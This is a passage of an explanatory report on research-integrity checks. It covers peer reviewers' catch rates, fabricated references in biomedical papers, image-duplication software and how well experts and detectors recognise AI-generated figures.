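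These experiments are more than twenty years old and mainly tested whether reviewers notice errors of method. None planted a fabricated figure. Researchers have used the technique since, at least on a small scale. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a 2017 pilot trial, planted ten errors in each of five neurology manuscripts to teach trainee doctors how to review. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of errors that nobody planted, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

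The *BMJ* reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful or less careful. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who continued (2.1 against 2.7), so the later averages probably overstate slightly how many errors reviewers catch. Even allowing for both problems, a catch rate of 30% looks poor.

### Time and workload

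*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper and trained reviewers spent 117. The trained reviewers found more errors in the second paper in roughly the same time, so time was not the only limit on how many errors the untrained reviewers found.

Time matters more for checking figures. To find a duplicated image, a reviewer has to compare panels in pairs, and *n* panels make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a paper with 30 panels has 435. Comparing them all at five seconds a pair would take 36 minutes, a third of the average review, and the reviewer would still miss images reused from other papers.

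Reviewers' combined workload can be very large. ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or 3.9 per submission, according to organisers' figures cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If each review took as long as those by untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, the total would be about 138,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 69 people.

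If submissions doubled and reviewers gave no more hours in total, each review would get half the time, or about 54 minutes at the *BMJ* pace. Conferences can recruit more reviewers as they grow, so the ICLR totals don't establish that time per paper has fallen, but they indicate how much expert labour a conference must find each year to keep that time steady.

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the load rises faster than the supply of reviewers. Reviewers in the model can assess a paper carefully or rely on cheap signals of quality, such as whether it looks complete. They prefer the cheap method when

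δt·L > η·Δq + d

Here L is the workload, δt is the value of the time saved per unit of work, η·Δq is the value the reviewer places on being more accurate, and d is any other disadvantage of skimming. Only the left side grows with the workload, so beyond some point a reviewer who used to be careful does better by skimming. Skimming then gives authors more reason to write papers that merely look good, and if such papers are easy to produce, the workload rises again.

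Under some conditions, the model has two stable outcomes, one with careful reviewers and one with careless ones, and a community can get stuck with careless reviewing even if everyone would prefer the alternative. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they don't show whether ICLR is close to getting stuck this way. A conference could escape by finding more reviewers or making claims easier to verify.

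### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer, and the volunteers gave it sooner.

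Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that they had added 50 cases of breast cancer to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed only 12%.

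A human searcher's catch rate *s* tends to fall as *p*, the share of faulty items, falls. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, as if they wanted stronger evidence before saying yes. A reviewer who does the same wrongly flags fewer honest authors but misses more guilty ones.

Image duplication is rare enough that people looking for it may miss it because they don't expect to find it. Bik and colleagues found it in 3.8% of papers, but it is much rarer among the pairs of panels that a checker compares. In a 30-panel paper with one duplicated panel, only one pair in 435 matches. This rarity probably affects people who screen images all day more than ordinary reviewers, who mostly aren't searching for duplicates. It may also affect people who check a mostly reliable AI system, because they would come to expect nothing wrong after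 a long run of sound work. One remedy is to mix known faults into the work, which makes faults less rare and also measures how many the checkers catch.

### Looking for something else

People can also miss something large and strange because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had pasted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

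Reviewers may also miss errors because journals ask them about originality, methods and statistics. A reviewer may glance at a blot only to confirm that the band for the treated cells is fainter. The screening trial at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* fits this explanation, since the journal found problems that reviewers had missed when it checked the images specifically. Most of those reviewers could presumably have seen the problems too if asked to look.

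But a fabricated figure is often more like a fake nodule than a gorilla. Inattention can explain why a reviewer overlooks the same panel under two different captions, but not why she accepts a fake band that looks real however long she studies it. Whether experts can recognise AI-made images when they try is a separate question.

### References that anyone could look up

When a reviewer passes a fabricated blot, it is hard to know whether she was fooled by it or never examined it. Fabricated references help distinguish these cases, because anyone can usually detect one by searching for its title. Since this takes so little skill, reviewers who let fabricated references through probably didn't check them.

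In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they used software to check 97.1 million references against four databases and found 4,046, in 2,810 papers, that matched no existing publication. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

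Those rates count references, not papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One in 277 is 36 per 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 averaged about 1.6 fabricated references each. Over the whole period, 91% of affected papers had only one or two. In one of the worse cases, a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. The fake references matched the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists.

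Only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, so a search for fabrications needs a very low false-alarm rate. A checker that wrongly flagged one sound reference in 10,000 would have produced some 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabrications the team reported. CIDRAP gives the precision of the team's system as 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. If that holds for the full set, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms, or fewer than four for every million references checked.

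Other counts have been badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about AI were fabricated. A re-audit of 50 such surveys, using their source files, found a rate of about 0.14%. Errors in extracting and classifying the citations had produced nearly all of the original total.

The *Lancet* audit, by contrast, probably counted too few fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications their system missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of references that matched no known work, then subtracted the share that had failed to match before chatbots became common, which mostly reflects formatting problems and obscure sources. By August 2025, the excess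 in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, was 0.27% of references. Topaz's rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013%, twenty times lower. Much of the gap may come from the excluded references, since a paper that doesn't exist will often have no identifier. Both teams found a steep rise from 2024.

Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 preprints (papers posted online before review) from the biology server bioRxiv to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. So at most about 15% were removed before publication, and authors or copy editors may have removed some of those without any help from reviewers. The sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, so reviewers may have stopped other fabricated references. Still, 15% is only half the share of major errors that reviewers found in the *BMJ* trial, even though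 finding those errors took some knowledge of how clinical trials work.

Moderators at the preprint server arXiv don't systematically check reference lists, yet they kept out about a fifth of the fabricated references submitted. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted, presumably because careless authors also make mistakes that are easier to see. Moderators would catch far fewer fabricated references in papers that were otherwise good.

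Reviewers in computer science have not done much better, even though they should know how chatbots behave. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at language-processing conferences, and suggests that reviewers under time pressure may not check citations enough.

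The papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 39 checkable references. At a minute per reference, looking them all up would take more than a third of the time spent on a typical review, and two or three reviewers might each repeat the same work. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that it is unreasonable to expect this of reviewers and that publishers should run automated checks before review begins. Training reviewers to judge references better would do little good if they never look them up. Someone overseeing AI-written research likewise needs to know which faults people can't see and which ones nobody has the job of checking.

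People who check for fake references can still miss them. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he started the audit after using a chatbot to polish his own commentary. He knew that chatbots invent sources, so he checked the references, but he missed a fake one that the chatbot had added, and the journal's editor queried it.

Journals also seem to correct few of these errors after publication. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers had received no correction or retraction. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

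AI models may be getting better at avoiding fake citations. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the citations from an early version of ChatGPT were fake. The newer models GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, although some other current models still do. Papers are published some time after the models that helped write them are released, so the rate of fake citations in journals could keep rising before it falls. If it does fall, reviewers will have even less reason to check for the fake ones that remain.

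## What do forensic screening tools catch, and what do they miss?

Several publishers already run automated checks on images, and Topaz wants them to do the same for references. A reviewer would need about half an hour to compare every pair of panels in a 30-panel paper. Software can do it in seconds and can also search millions of images from other papers.

### How software finds a copied image

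The best-known commercial tools, Imagetwin and Proofig, are proprietary, but Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, describe a similar system in full. They built it to link papers from the same paper mill.

The system first extracts the figures from each PDF. Most biology figures contain several panels, so a model trained on thousands of labelled figures finds the edges of each panel and sorts it by type, such as microscope image or blot. This step also discards letters and diagrams, which look alike across papers and would cause false matches.

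A neural network then turns each panel into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The researchers chose a network whose output changes little when someone resizes, crops, mirrors or recolours a picture, so a copy and its original get similar lists. Comparing lists is quick, and for each panel the system picks the 400 most similar panels from other papers. These are only candidates, since two honest photographs of liver tissue may also look alike.

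A slower step checks whether two panels share the same details. The software marks distinctive points in each panel, such as a speck or the corner of a cell, and describes the area around each point in a way that doesn't depend on its size or angle. It pairs up similar points, then looks for a single combination of shifting, turning and stretching that would lay the first panel's points on top of the second's. At least 20 pairs must fit that combination, because chance matches are scattered and don't line up this way. The software also repeats the search with one panel mirrored, because flipping changes the descriptions.

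Finally, the system draws a boundary around the matched points and calculates how much of each panel lies inside it:

shared content = area inside the boundary / area of the panel

If one panel is a crop showing half of another, the shared area is 100% of the crop and 50% of the original. The system links any two panels where either percentage is at least 1%, and a person then decides whether the link matters.

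Comparing two images can reveal duplication even when each is a good photograph of real cells. Two different samples won't have the same specks and stray cells in the same places, so panels that match in this way show the same sample, whatever their captions say. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) confirm a match. They lay one image over the other in Photoshop and subtract the colours, which turns identical areas black. The *forensic tools* that the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) introduced in 2005 are Photoshop add-ons that include a similar comparison with a coloured overlay.

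Cardenuto and colleagues tested their system on 121 papers that Bik and others had attributed to one paper mill, mixed with 4,604 papers that had no known problems. It linked all 121 and wrongly flagged 21 of the others, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a positive predictive value of 85%. Most of the false alarms involved openly licensed pictures reused with proper credit. The perfect catch rate overstates the system's ability, because people had identified the 121 papers by noticing their shared images, so the test could not include mill papers whose copied images nobody had noticed.

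Blots were the hardest images to match, since they are blurry and have few distinctive points. In one group of 18 related blots, the system found only seven. It could still link the papers containing those blots through other images, so the software has several chances to catch a paper mill that reuses many images.

False matches become a bigger problem as the image database grows. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) reports that Imagetwin's database grew from about 50 million to 75 million images in 2024. Checking a paper with 30 panels against 75 million images means comparing more than two billion pairs. If one in 100 million unrelated pairs produced a false match, the paper would have about 22 of them. *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse* (2020) proposes measuring how often matches arise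 by chance, so that software can discard trivial matches and investigators can judge how confident to be in the rest. This would also protect people who are wrongly accused.

### Trials on real papers

In 2023, the biologist Sholto David checked 715 papers for inappropriate image duplication, first by eye and then with the software Imagetwin. His paper, *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, reports duplications in 115 of them (16%), including 41 that he had missed by eye. A practised reader looking only for duplications therefore missed at least 36% of the papers that contained them. Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, gives slightly different numbers, with 63 papers found by eye and the same 41 missed, or 39%. It adds that the software found almost all of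 the 63 and worked two to three times as fast as David.

These numbers can't give a true catch rate for either David or the software, because nobody knows how many duplications both of them missed. David also judged the software's matches by himself. Reviewers of his preprint asked for a second judge and for more discussion of false positives.

Publishers' trials do better on false alarms, because editors can ask the authors what happened. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports the results of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) trial of Proofig at nine journals, on manuscripts close to acceptance. ASM used Imagetwin at 15 journals, on manuscripts it had already accepted.

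| | AACR, January 2021 to May 2022 | ASM, March 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts screened | 1,367 | 2,627 |
| Manuscripts with apparent duplication | 207 | 248 |
| Not duplicates after all | 12 | Not reported |
| Unintentional, according to the authors | 131 | Most |
| Intentional, for presentation | 58 | Not reported |
| Withdrawn, rejected or acceptance revoked | 5 | 6 |

About 94% of AACR's queries concerned real duplications. That figure reflects the work of both the software and an editor, who removed weak matches before contacting any authors. ASM was stricter and reported a problem only if Imagetwin, a specialist's inspection and the Photoshop comparison all agreed. This reduces false alarms, but a duplication goes unreported if any one of the three misses it.

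AACR also had five editors check 27 manuscripts by eye and then with Proofig. By eye, they spent an average of eight minutes per manuscript and found five duplications. With the software, they spent 4.4 minutes and found 11. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the manuscripts a second time, but familiarity alone is unlikely to have doubled the number found.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report that 3.9% of ASM's accepted manuscripts contained duplications, and take the similarity to Bik's 3.8% as a sign that the problem has not grown. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by all 6,416 accepted, including those without suitable images. Of the manuscripts that ASM screened, 9.4% had duplications. This is a closer comparison, because Bik sampled papers that mentioned western blots. The higher rate doesn't prove that duplication has become more common, because software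 finds more of it than a person does and ASM also counted control images that authors had reused without saying so.

Both publishers stopped very few papers, about one in 270 at AACR and one in 440 at ASM. Most of the duplications had ordinary explanations, such as a forgotten placeholder image. Correcting them is worthwhile because a wrong image misleads readers whatever the author intended. But the trials are weak evidence of how much fabrication the software stops, because a dishonest author who is queried can call the duplicate a mix-up and supply another image, which removes the only visible sign of a problem.

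ASM was tougher in a dozen cases. It revoked acceptance when authors couldn't provide the original data or a good explanation, and in three cases it asked them to repeat the experiment. A typical duplication took 14 emails to settle, and some took as many as 42. Even so, resolving a problem before publication took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards.

The software has found far more in some parts of the published literature. Aquarius and colleagues set out to review animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. They grew suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, yet no drug works well in patients. They checked all 608 papers by eye and with Imagetwin, and judged 243 (40%) problematic, nearly all because of their images. In 133 papers, an image overlapped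 with one in a different paper.

### Images that the software can't match

Tools that search for copied images miss some kinds of misuse. A researcher can photograph two separate areas of one tissue sample and present them as two animals. As Aquarius and colleagues point out, nobody can detect this from the images unless the two areas overlap. Honest graphs of different data often look nearly identical, so Cardenuto and colleagues left graphs out of their tests. ASM's version of Imagetwin could not find problems in graphs either. A search for copied images is therefore unlikely to catch someone who invents numbers and plots them. Other software can check whether reported statistics agree with each other. Statcheck, for example, recalculates the *p*-values in a paper from its other reported results, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.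 This check won't catch a fabricator who runs a proper analysis on invented data.

The tools sometimes miss even ordinary duplicates. Aquarius and colleagues found some by eye that Imagetwin had missed, and the result can depend on whether the user uploads a whole PDF or a single high-resolution image. A tool also can't match an image to an original that isn't in its database. Bik told Times Higher Education (*New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, 2026) that she now uses both Imagetwin and Proofig but still scans papers by eye. She also warned that the tools may wrongly flag low-contrast images in older papers.

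Better software is difficult to build and test without good examples. *BioTamperNet* (2026) notes that programs designed for everyday photographs struggle with the subtle textures of biomedical images. *Rescind* (2026) describes a shortage of public collections of forged biomedical images and introduces a collection of 600,000 artificial forgeries in response. A catch rate measured on artificial forgeries applies to real fraud only if real forgers work in similar ways. The same caution applies to accuracy figures that vendors publish for their own products.

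### Odd phrases and advertisements

Screening software can also look for signs of fraud in a paper's text. The Problematic Paper Screener, run by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches the literature for tortured phrases such as "amino corrosive", a garbled form of "amino acid". In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac count a paper as tortured if it contains at least five such phrases, or fewer if a person has also judged it problematic. By that rule, the screener had identified 20,066 papers published between 2005 and 2024.

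One or two odd phrases in a paper might come from a poor translation, but that explanation is less likely for the papers at the worst conference, held in Ethiopia in January 2024 under the name of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Of its 324 papers, 260 contained nonsensical text, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. Readers on PubPeer had criticised the integrity of papers written by 31 of the 134 listed reviewers. By February 2025, IEEE had attached warnings to only 15 of the 260 papers.

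In 2022, IOP Publishing retracted 350 papers from two sets of conference proceedings after Cabanac and his colleagues found tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). The publisher also found peer review reports with identical content and promised to screen every submission with software that detects tortured phrases, according to Editage's *IOP Publishing renounces 350 papers due to systematic and citation manipulation*. Yet in October 2026 it was still retracting the nearly 100 papers that included "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes".

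That doesn't necessarily mean the new check failed. The "shrewd homes" paper appeared in volume 872 of its series, well before volume 1145, which contained some of the papers IOP retracted in 2022. So it was already in print when IOP promised to screen submissions. Software could have found the paper at any time in the following four years, but someone would have had to run the software on old papers and act on the result.

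A tortured phrase is evidence of disguised copying, which is different from fabricating data. Other text-screening tools check whether a claim about the experiment could be true. Byrne and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé built one program that verifies the gene sequences named in a paper and another that looks for unverifiable human cell lines, according to The Scientist's *Detection or Deception*. Byrne calls such programs shortcuts because repeating every experiment to prove fabrication would cost too much.

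Publishers also use classifiers, programs that learn from known examples and score new papers by how closely they resemble those examples. Springer Nature's Geppetto looks for AI-generated nonsense as a sign of a paper mill. Published tests of such classifiers on papers with known answers are hard to find, so there is little basis for estimating their catch rates or false-alarm rates. The same is true of the STM Integrity Hub, which lets publishers compare their submissions with one another's. HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale*, a vendor's blog post, credits the hub with helping journals detect manuscripts sent to several publishers at once. A single publisher could not detect these duplicate submissions from its own files.

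The largest recent success came from evidence outside the papers. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin and her colleagues collected 4,407 advertisements for authorship of conference papers from more than 200 channels on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook. They then searched for published papers with the same or nearly the same titles and found 2,062 in IEEE proceedings. In October 2026, IEEE retracted 1,417 of these at once, in what research-integrity experts called the largest single batch of retractions by an academic publisher, according to 王 (2026), in *创纪录的撤稿*. Including earlier retractions, IEEE had by then withdrawn 1,622 of the 2,062, or 79%.

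This method works however convincing a paper looks, because it never examines the contents. But it can find only papers whose sellers publicly advertise a recognisable title. Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* gives IEEE's estimate that the papers make up less than 0.06% of its conference publications over six years. The estimate covers only papers that somebody traced to an advertisement, so the share that mills produced may be higher.

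In *Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards*, Hoch and Chenette give figures from *PLOS ONE*, where they both work, on what a combination of such measures can do. They report that the journal dealt with 50 large cases between 2021 and 2024, involving paper mills, manipulated peer review or problems with authorship. For each published paper affected by such cases, the journal flagged 0.7 submissions in 2022 and 9.09 in 2024, which means it caught 41% of the known papers before publication in 2022 and 90% in 2024. The improvement is probably real, since the number of affected publications fell from 530 to 427 while suspicious submissions rose about tenfold. But 90% is likely to be too high, because some bad papers that got through have probably not been discovered yet.

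### When fraud changes

All of these tools look for traces of methods that somebody has already discovered. If authors and paper mills change their methods, a tool can catch a much smaller share of fabricated papers even though it still detects the old methods equally well. Suppose that software catches 90% of papers with duplicated images and no other fabricated papers. If 80% of fabricated papers contain duplicated images, the software catches 72% of all fabricated papers. If fabricators learn to avoid copying and that share drops to 20%, it catches 18%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise a 90% catch rate for duplicates, and a journal that saw fewer flagged papers might conclude that fraud had declined.

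Tortured phrases are themselves a response to plagiarism detectors, and a modern chatbot can now reword a stolen paragraph without leaving any "shrewd homes" behind. Images may be going the same way. Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, describes chemists who used to stitch fake spectra together by hand and can now have AI generate them, along with the raw data. (He adds that people can also train AI to find tiny duplications inside spectra.)

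Retraction records are a poor guide to how far this shift has gone. In *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha studied 2,078 papers retracted over problems with their images. Duplication was a reason for 88% of the retractions, and only one involved an image generated by a computer or AI. Generated images may have been rare when most of these papers came out, but investigators are also much better at finding duplicates than generated images.

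But many people who commit fraud don't adapt. In 2014, Springer Nature and IEEE retracted more than 100 papers of computer-generated gibberish, and a free detector came out the following year. Six years later, IOP was retracting five more computer-generated papers, according to Retraction Watch's *publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021). The conference in Ethiopia took place more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, yet its papers still had 11 tortured phrases per paper. Old methods of fraud persist where nobody checks for them, so a tool that looks obsolete can still be worth running.

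Screening also makes fraud more work. Copying a blot takes almost no effort, but to avoid a match, a fabricator has to run a real gel, draw a convincing fake or find an image that no database contains. The advertisements that Abalkina's team collected priced first authorship of a conference paper at between $43 and $400, which leaves little money for extra work on each paper. Screening helps less when these alternatives are easy, and image generators are making convincing fakes very easy to produce.

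The strongest argument for these tools may be that fabricators can't change papers that are already in print. Any program written later can still check a figure that fooled reviewers in 2012. Of the 243 problematic papers on brain haemorrhage, 231 had not been flagged until Aquarius and colleagues examined them, and some of those were more than ten years old. Old cases can also cost institutions money. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle a lawsuit that David brought after he wrote about duplicated images in its researchers' papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*.

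Journals have been slower to act on what the software finds. By the end of July 2025, they had retracted 19 of the 243 papers and corrected 55. Aquarius and colleagues still found image problems in nine of the corrected papers.

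## Can experts or software recognise figures made by AI?

A figure AI generates from scratch can escape a search for duplicates because it has no original to match. Editing by hand also tends to leave repeated patches and stray straight lines, according to Chemistry World, but Mike Rossner, now an image-integrity consultant, told the magazine that in AI-generated images "those hallmarks are gone".

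A checker who has only the figure must judge whether it looks AI-generated. A person can try this by eye, and a program can search the pixels for statistical patterns that image generators tend to leave.

### Reviewers and altered images

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested both experts and software on western blots and on photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies and paired each with a version that AI had altered so that the experiment appeared to show the opposite result. Twenty-four researchers then judged which images were authentic. All had PhDs and more than five years' experience, were currently peer reviewers, and knew these types of image well.

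On average, the reviewers classified 50.5% of the images correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing. They flagged 38.5% of the altered images, but also 38.5% of the authentic ones (a specificity of 61.5%). Because the two rates were equal, a flag gave no information about whether an image had been altered. A larger panel of similar reviewers would probably do no better.

The reviewers differed more in how suspicious they were than in how accurate they were. The standard deviation was 18.9 percentage points for the catch rate but only 6.9 for accuracy, so reviewers who caught many fakes also tended to reject many genuine images. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore have raised both the catch rate and the share of genuine images rejected.

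Luo and colleagues also tested three commercial detectors, which score how likely an image is to come from AI, and compared them by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of authentic images wrongly flagged as the user lowers the score needed to flag an image. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic image, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

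AI or Not had the highest AUC, at 0.790, followed by Is It AI at 0.733 and Illuminarty at 0.485. The 104 images form 2,704 pairs of one fake and one authentic image, and an AUC of 0.790 means that AI or Not ranked about 2,140 of them correctly. With so few images, its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.695 to 0.885. A journal would also need to know how many fakes the detector catches at a false-alarm rate its staff can accept, and the researchers found no threshold clearly suitable for routine use.

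These results cover only two types of image. The researchers discarded failed forgeries, as a dishonest author would, so the catch rate applies only to fakes good enough to use and doesn't show how often AI produces them. The reviewers had no forensic training or practice beforehand, but they had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because their whole task was to judge whether images were authentic.

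The study also did not test duplicate detection. The altered images were made from published figures and still looked much like them, so a search for duplicates might have linked some of them to the originals.

### Students and radiologists

People did somewhat better in other studies. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed 816 German undergraduates eight genuine and eight artificial images of mouse kidney tissue. Students who had never seen such images classified 54.5% correctly, and those with experience of them classified 69.3% correctly. Ten of the 526 experienced students got all 16 right. If every experienced student had a 69.3% chance of classifying each image correctly, only one or two perfect scores would be expected, so a few people may be unusually good at the task.

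The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) summarises a study published in March in its journal *Radiology*. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. They first rated the technical quality of one set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew some images were synthetic, they classified 75% correctly on average.

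| Study | Who judged | Images | How AI made the fakes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 24 peer reviewers | Blots and tumour photographs | Altered authentic images | 50.5% |
| Hartung and colleagues | 290 students without experience | Mouse kidney tissue | Generated whole images | 54.5% |
| Hartung and colleagues | 526 students with experience | Mouse kidney tissue | Generated whole images | 69.3% |
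| RSNA | 17 radiologists, after a warning | X-rays | Generated whole images | 75% |

The X-ray study also tested four general-purpose AI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On X-rays made with ChatGPT, their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85%, while individual radiologists ranged from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from a specialised generator, the models ranged from 52% to 89% and the radiologists from 62% to 78%. GPT-4o missed some of the fakes in the first set, even though it had made them. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes, but images from newer generators are also harder to detect.

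The gap between the studies may be partly due to the kinds of image they used. A fake X-ray of a hand has to match a lot of anatomy, and radiologists who specialise in bones and muscles did better than their colleagues. A cropped blot is a row of smudges, so there is much less to get wrong. The fakes in Luo's study also started from real images, so much of what the reviewers saw could look right because it came from a real experiment.

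The studies also used different generators. Hartung and colleagues gave theirs only a few genuine images to learn from, and students found the fakes harder to spot when it had learned from 15 images than from three. The researchers warn against comparing detection rates across studies for this reason. The fall from 69.3% in 2024 to 50.5% in 2026 therefore doesn't measure how fast AI images are improving. A study would have to show the same images to all of these groups to separate the effects of image type, generator and expertise.

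Other results are closer to Luo's than to the X-ray study's. In a survey of 250 scientists about microscope images of nanomaterials, experts were right 40% to 51% of the time, according to *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026). *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists who inspected 75 generated blots missed 81.3% of them. One of the three had served on committees that investigate image falsification. The study gives no false-alarm rate for authentic blots, so it can't establish whether the specialists did better or worse than chance.

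Experience seems to help up to a point. Students who knew what kidney tissue looks like did clearly better than those who didn't, but radiologists with decades of practice were no more accurate than newer ones. In *When expertise fails*, a study of 31 dermatologists, trainees spotted an AI-generated picture of a skin condition more often than senior doctors did. That study used only one fake, so its result could easily be specific to that picture.

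Luo and colleagues suggest that reviewers should look for biological inconsistencies, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight, instead of digital flaws. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. The senior dermatologists could point to specific biological errors in the fabricated picture, though only after the researchers told them which one it was.

Without a warning, 41% of the radiologists noticed that a set of X-rays included fakes. This may be the most relevant result for ordinary peer review, where nobody warns the reviewer. The 75% is a share of images, not of radiologists, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't directly measure how much the warning helped. Someone reading an AI-written paper for its argument would probably be at least as likely as the radiologists to overlook a generated figure.

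### Why most alarms can be false

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 AI-generated blots and 48 real ones. The real blots came from papers published in 2015, before AI could plausibly have made them. The last column of this table shows the positive predictive value (the share of flagged images that are fake), calculated for a collection in which 2% of images are fake.

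| Detector | Fakes caught, of 48 | Real blots flagged, of 48 | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 | 4.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 | 2.4% |

The detector Is It AI? had a catch rate of 0.958 and a specificity of 0.542. Suppose a publisher uses it on 10,000 blots, of which 200 are fake. It would catch 192 of the fakes, but it would also flag 45.8% of the 9,800 real blots, or about 4,490. Only about 4% of the flagged blots would be fake, and the rest of the flags would cast suspicion on honest authors.

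The same detector is more useful for clearing images. Only eight fakes remain among the roughly 5,300 blots it passes, or about one in 640, compared with one in 50 before screening. But this depends on the detector catching nearly all fakes, which it may no longer do. Its AUC was 0.90 on Gosselin's images from 2024 and 0.73 on Luo's from 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the makers may have changed the detector between the tests and altered images may be harder to detect than fully generated ones. Still, the gap makes it risky to assume that a catch rate measured on one set of fakes will hold for another.

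Gosselin suggests using a detector only on papers that already look suspicious, for example because their authors have several retractions. If 20% of the images in those papers were fake, 34% of the images the detector flagged would actually be fake. This large improvement comes entirely from choosing which papers to check. The approach would miss any fake in a paper that had raised no suspicion.

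Cropping can also change the result. When Gosselin cut each blot from four lanes to two, Is It AI? caught 28 of the 48 fakes instead of 46, and flagged four of the real blots instead of 22. Its overall accuracy stayed at 75%. If 2% of blots were fake, 12.5% of those it flagged would now be fake, but it would miss about two fakes in five. Authors crop blots for many ordinary reasons, and the same image could pass or fail depending on where they cropped it.

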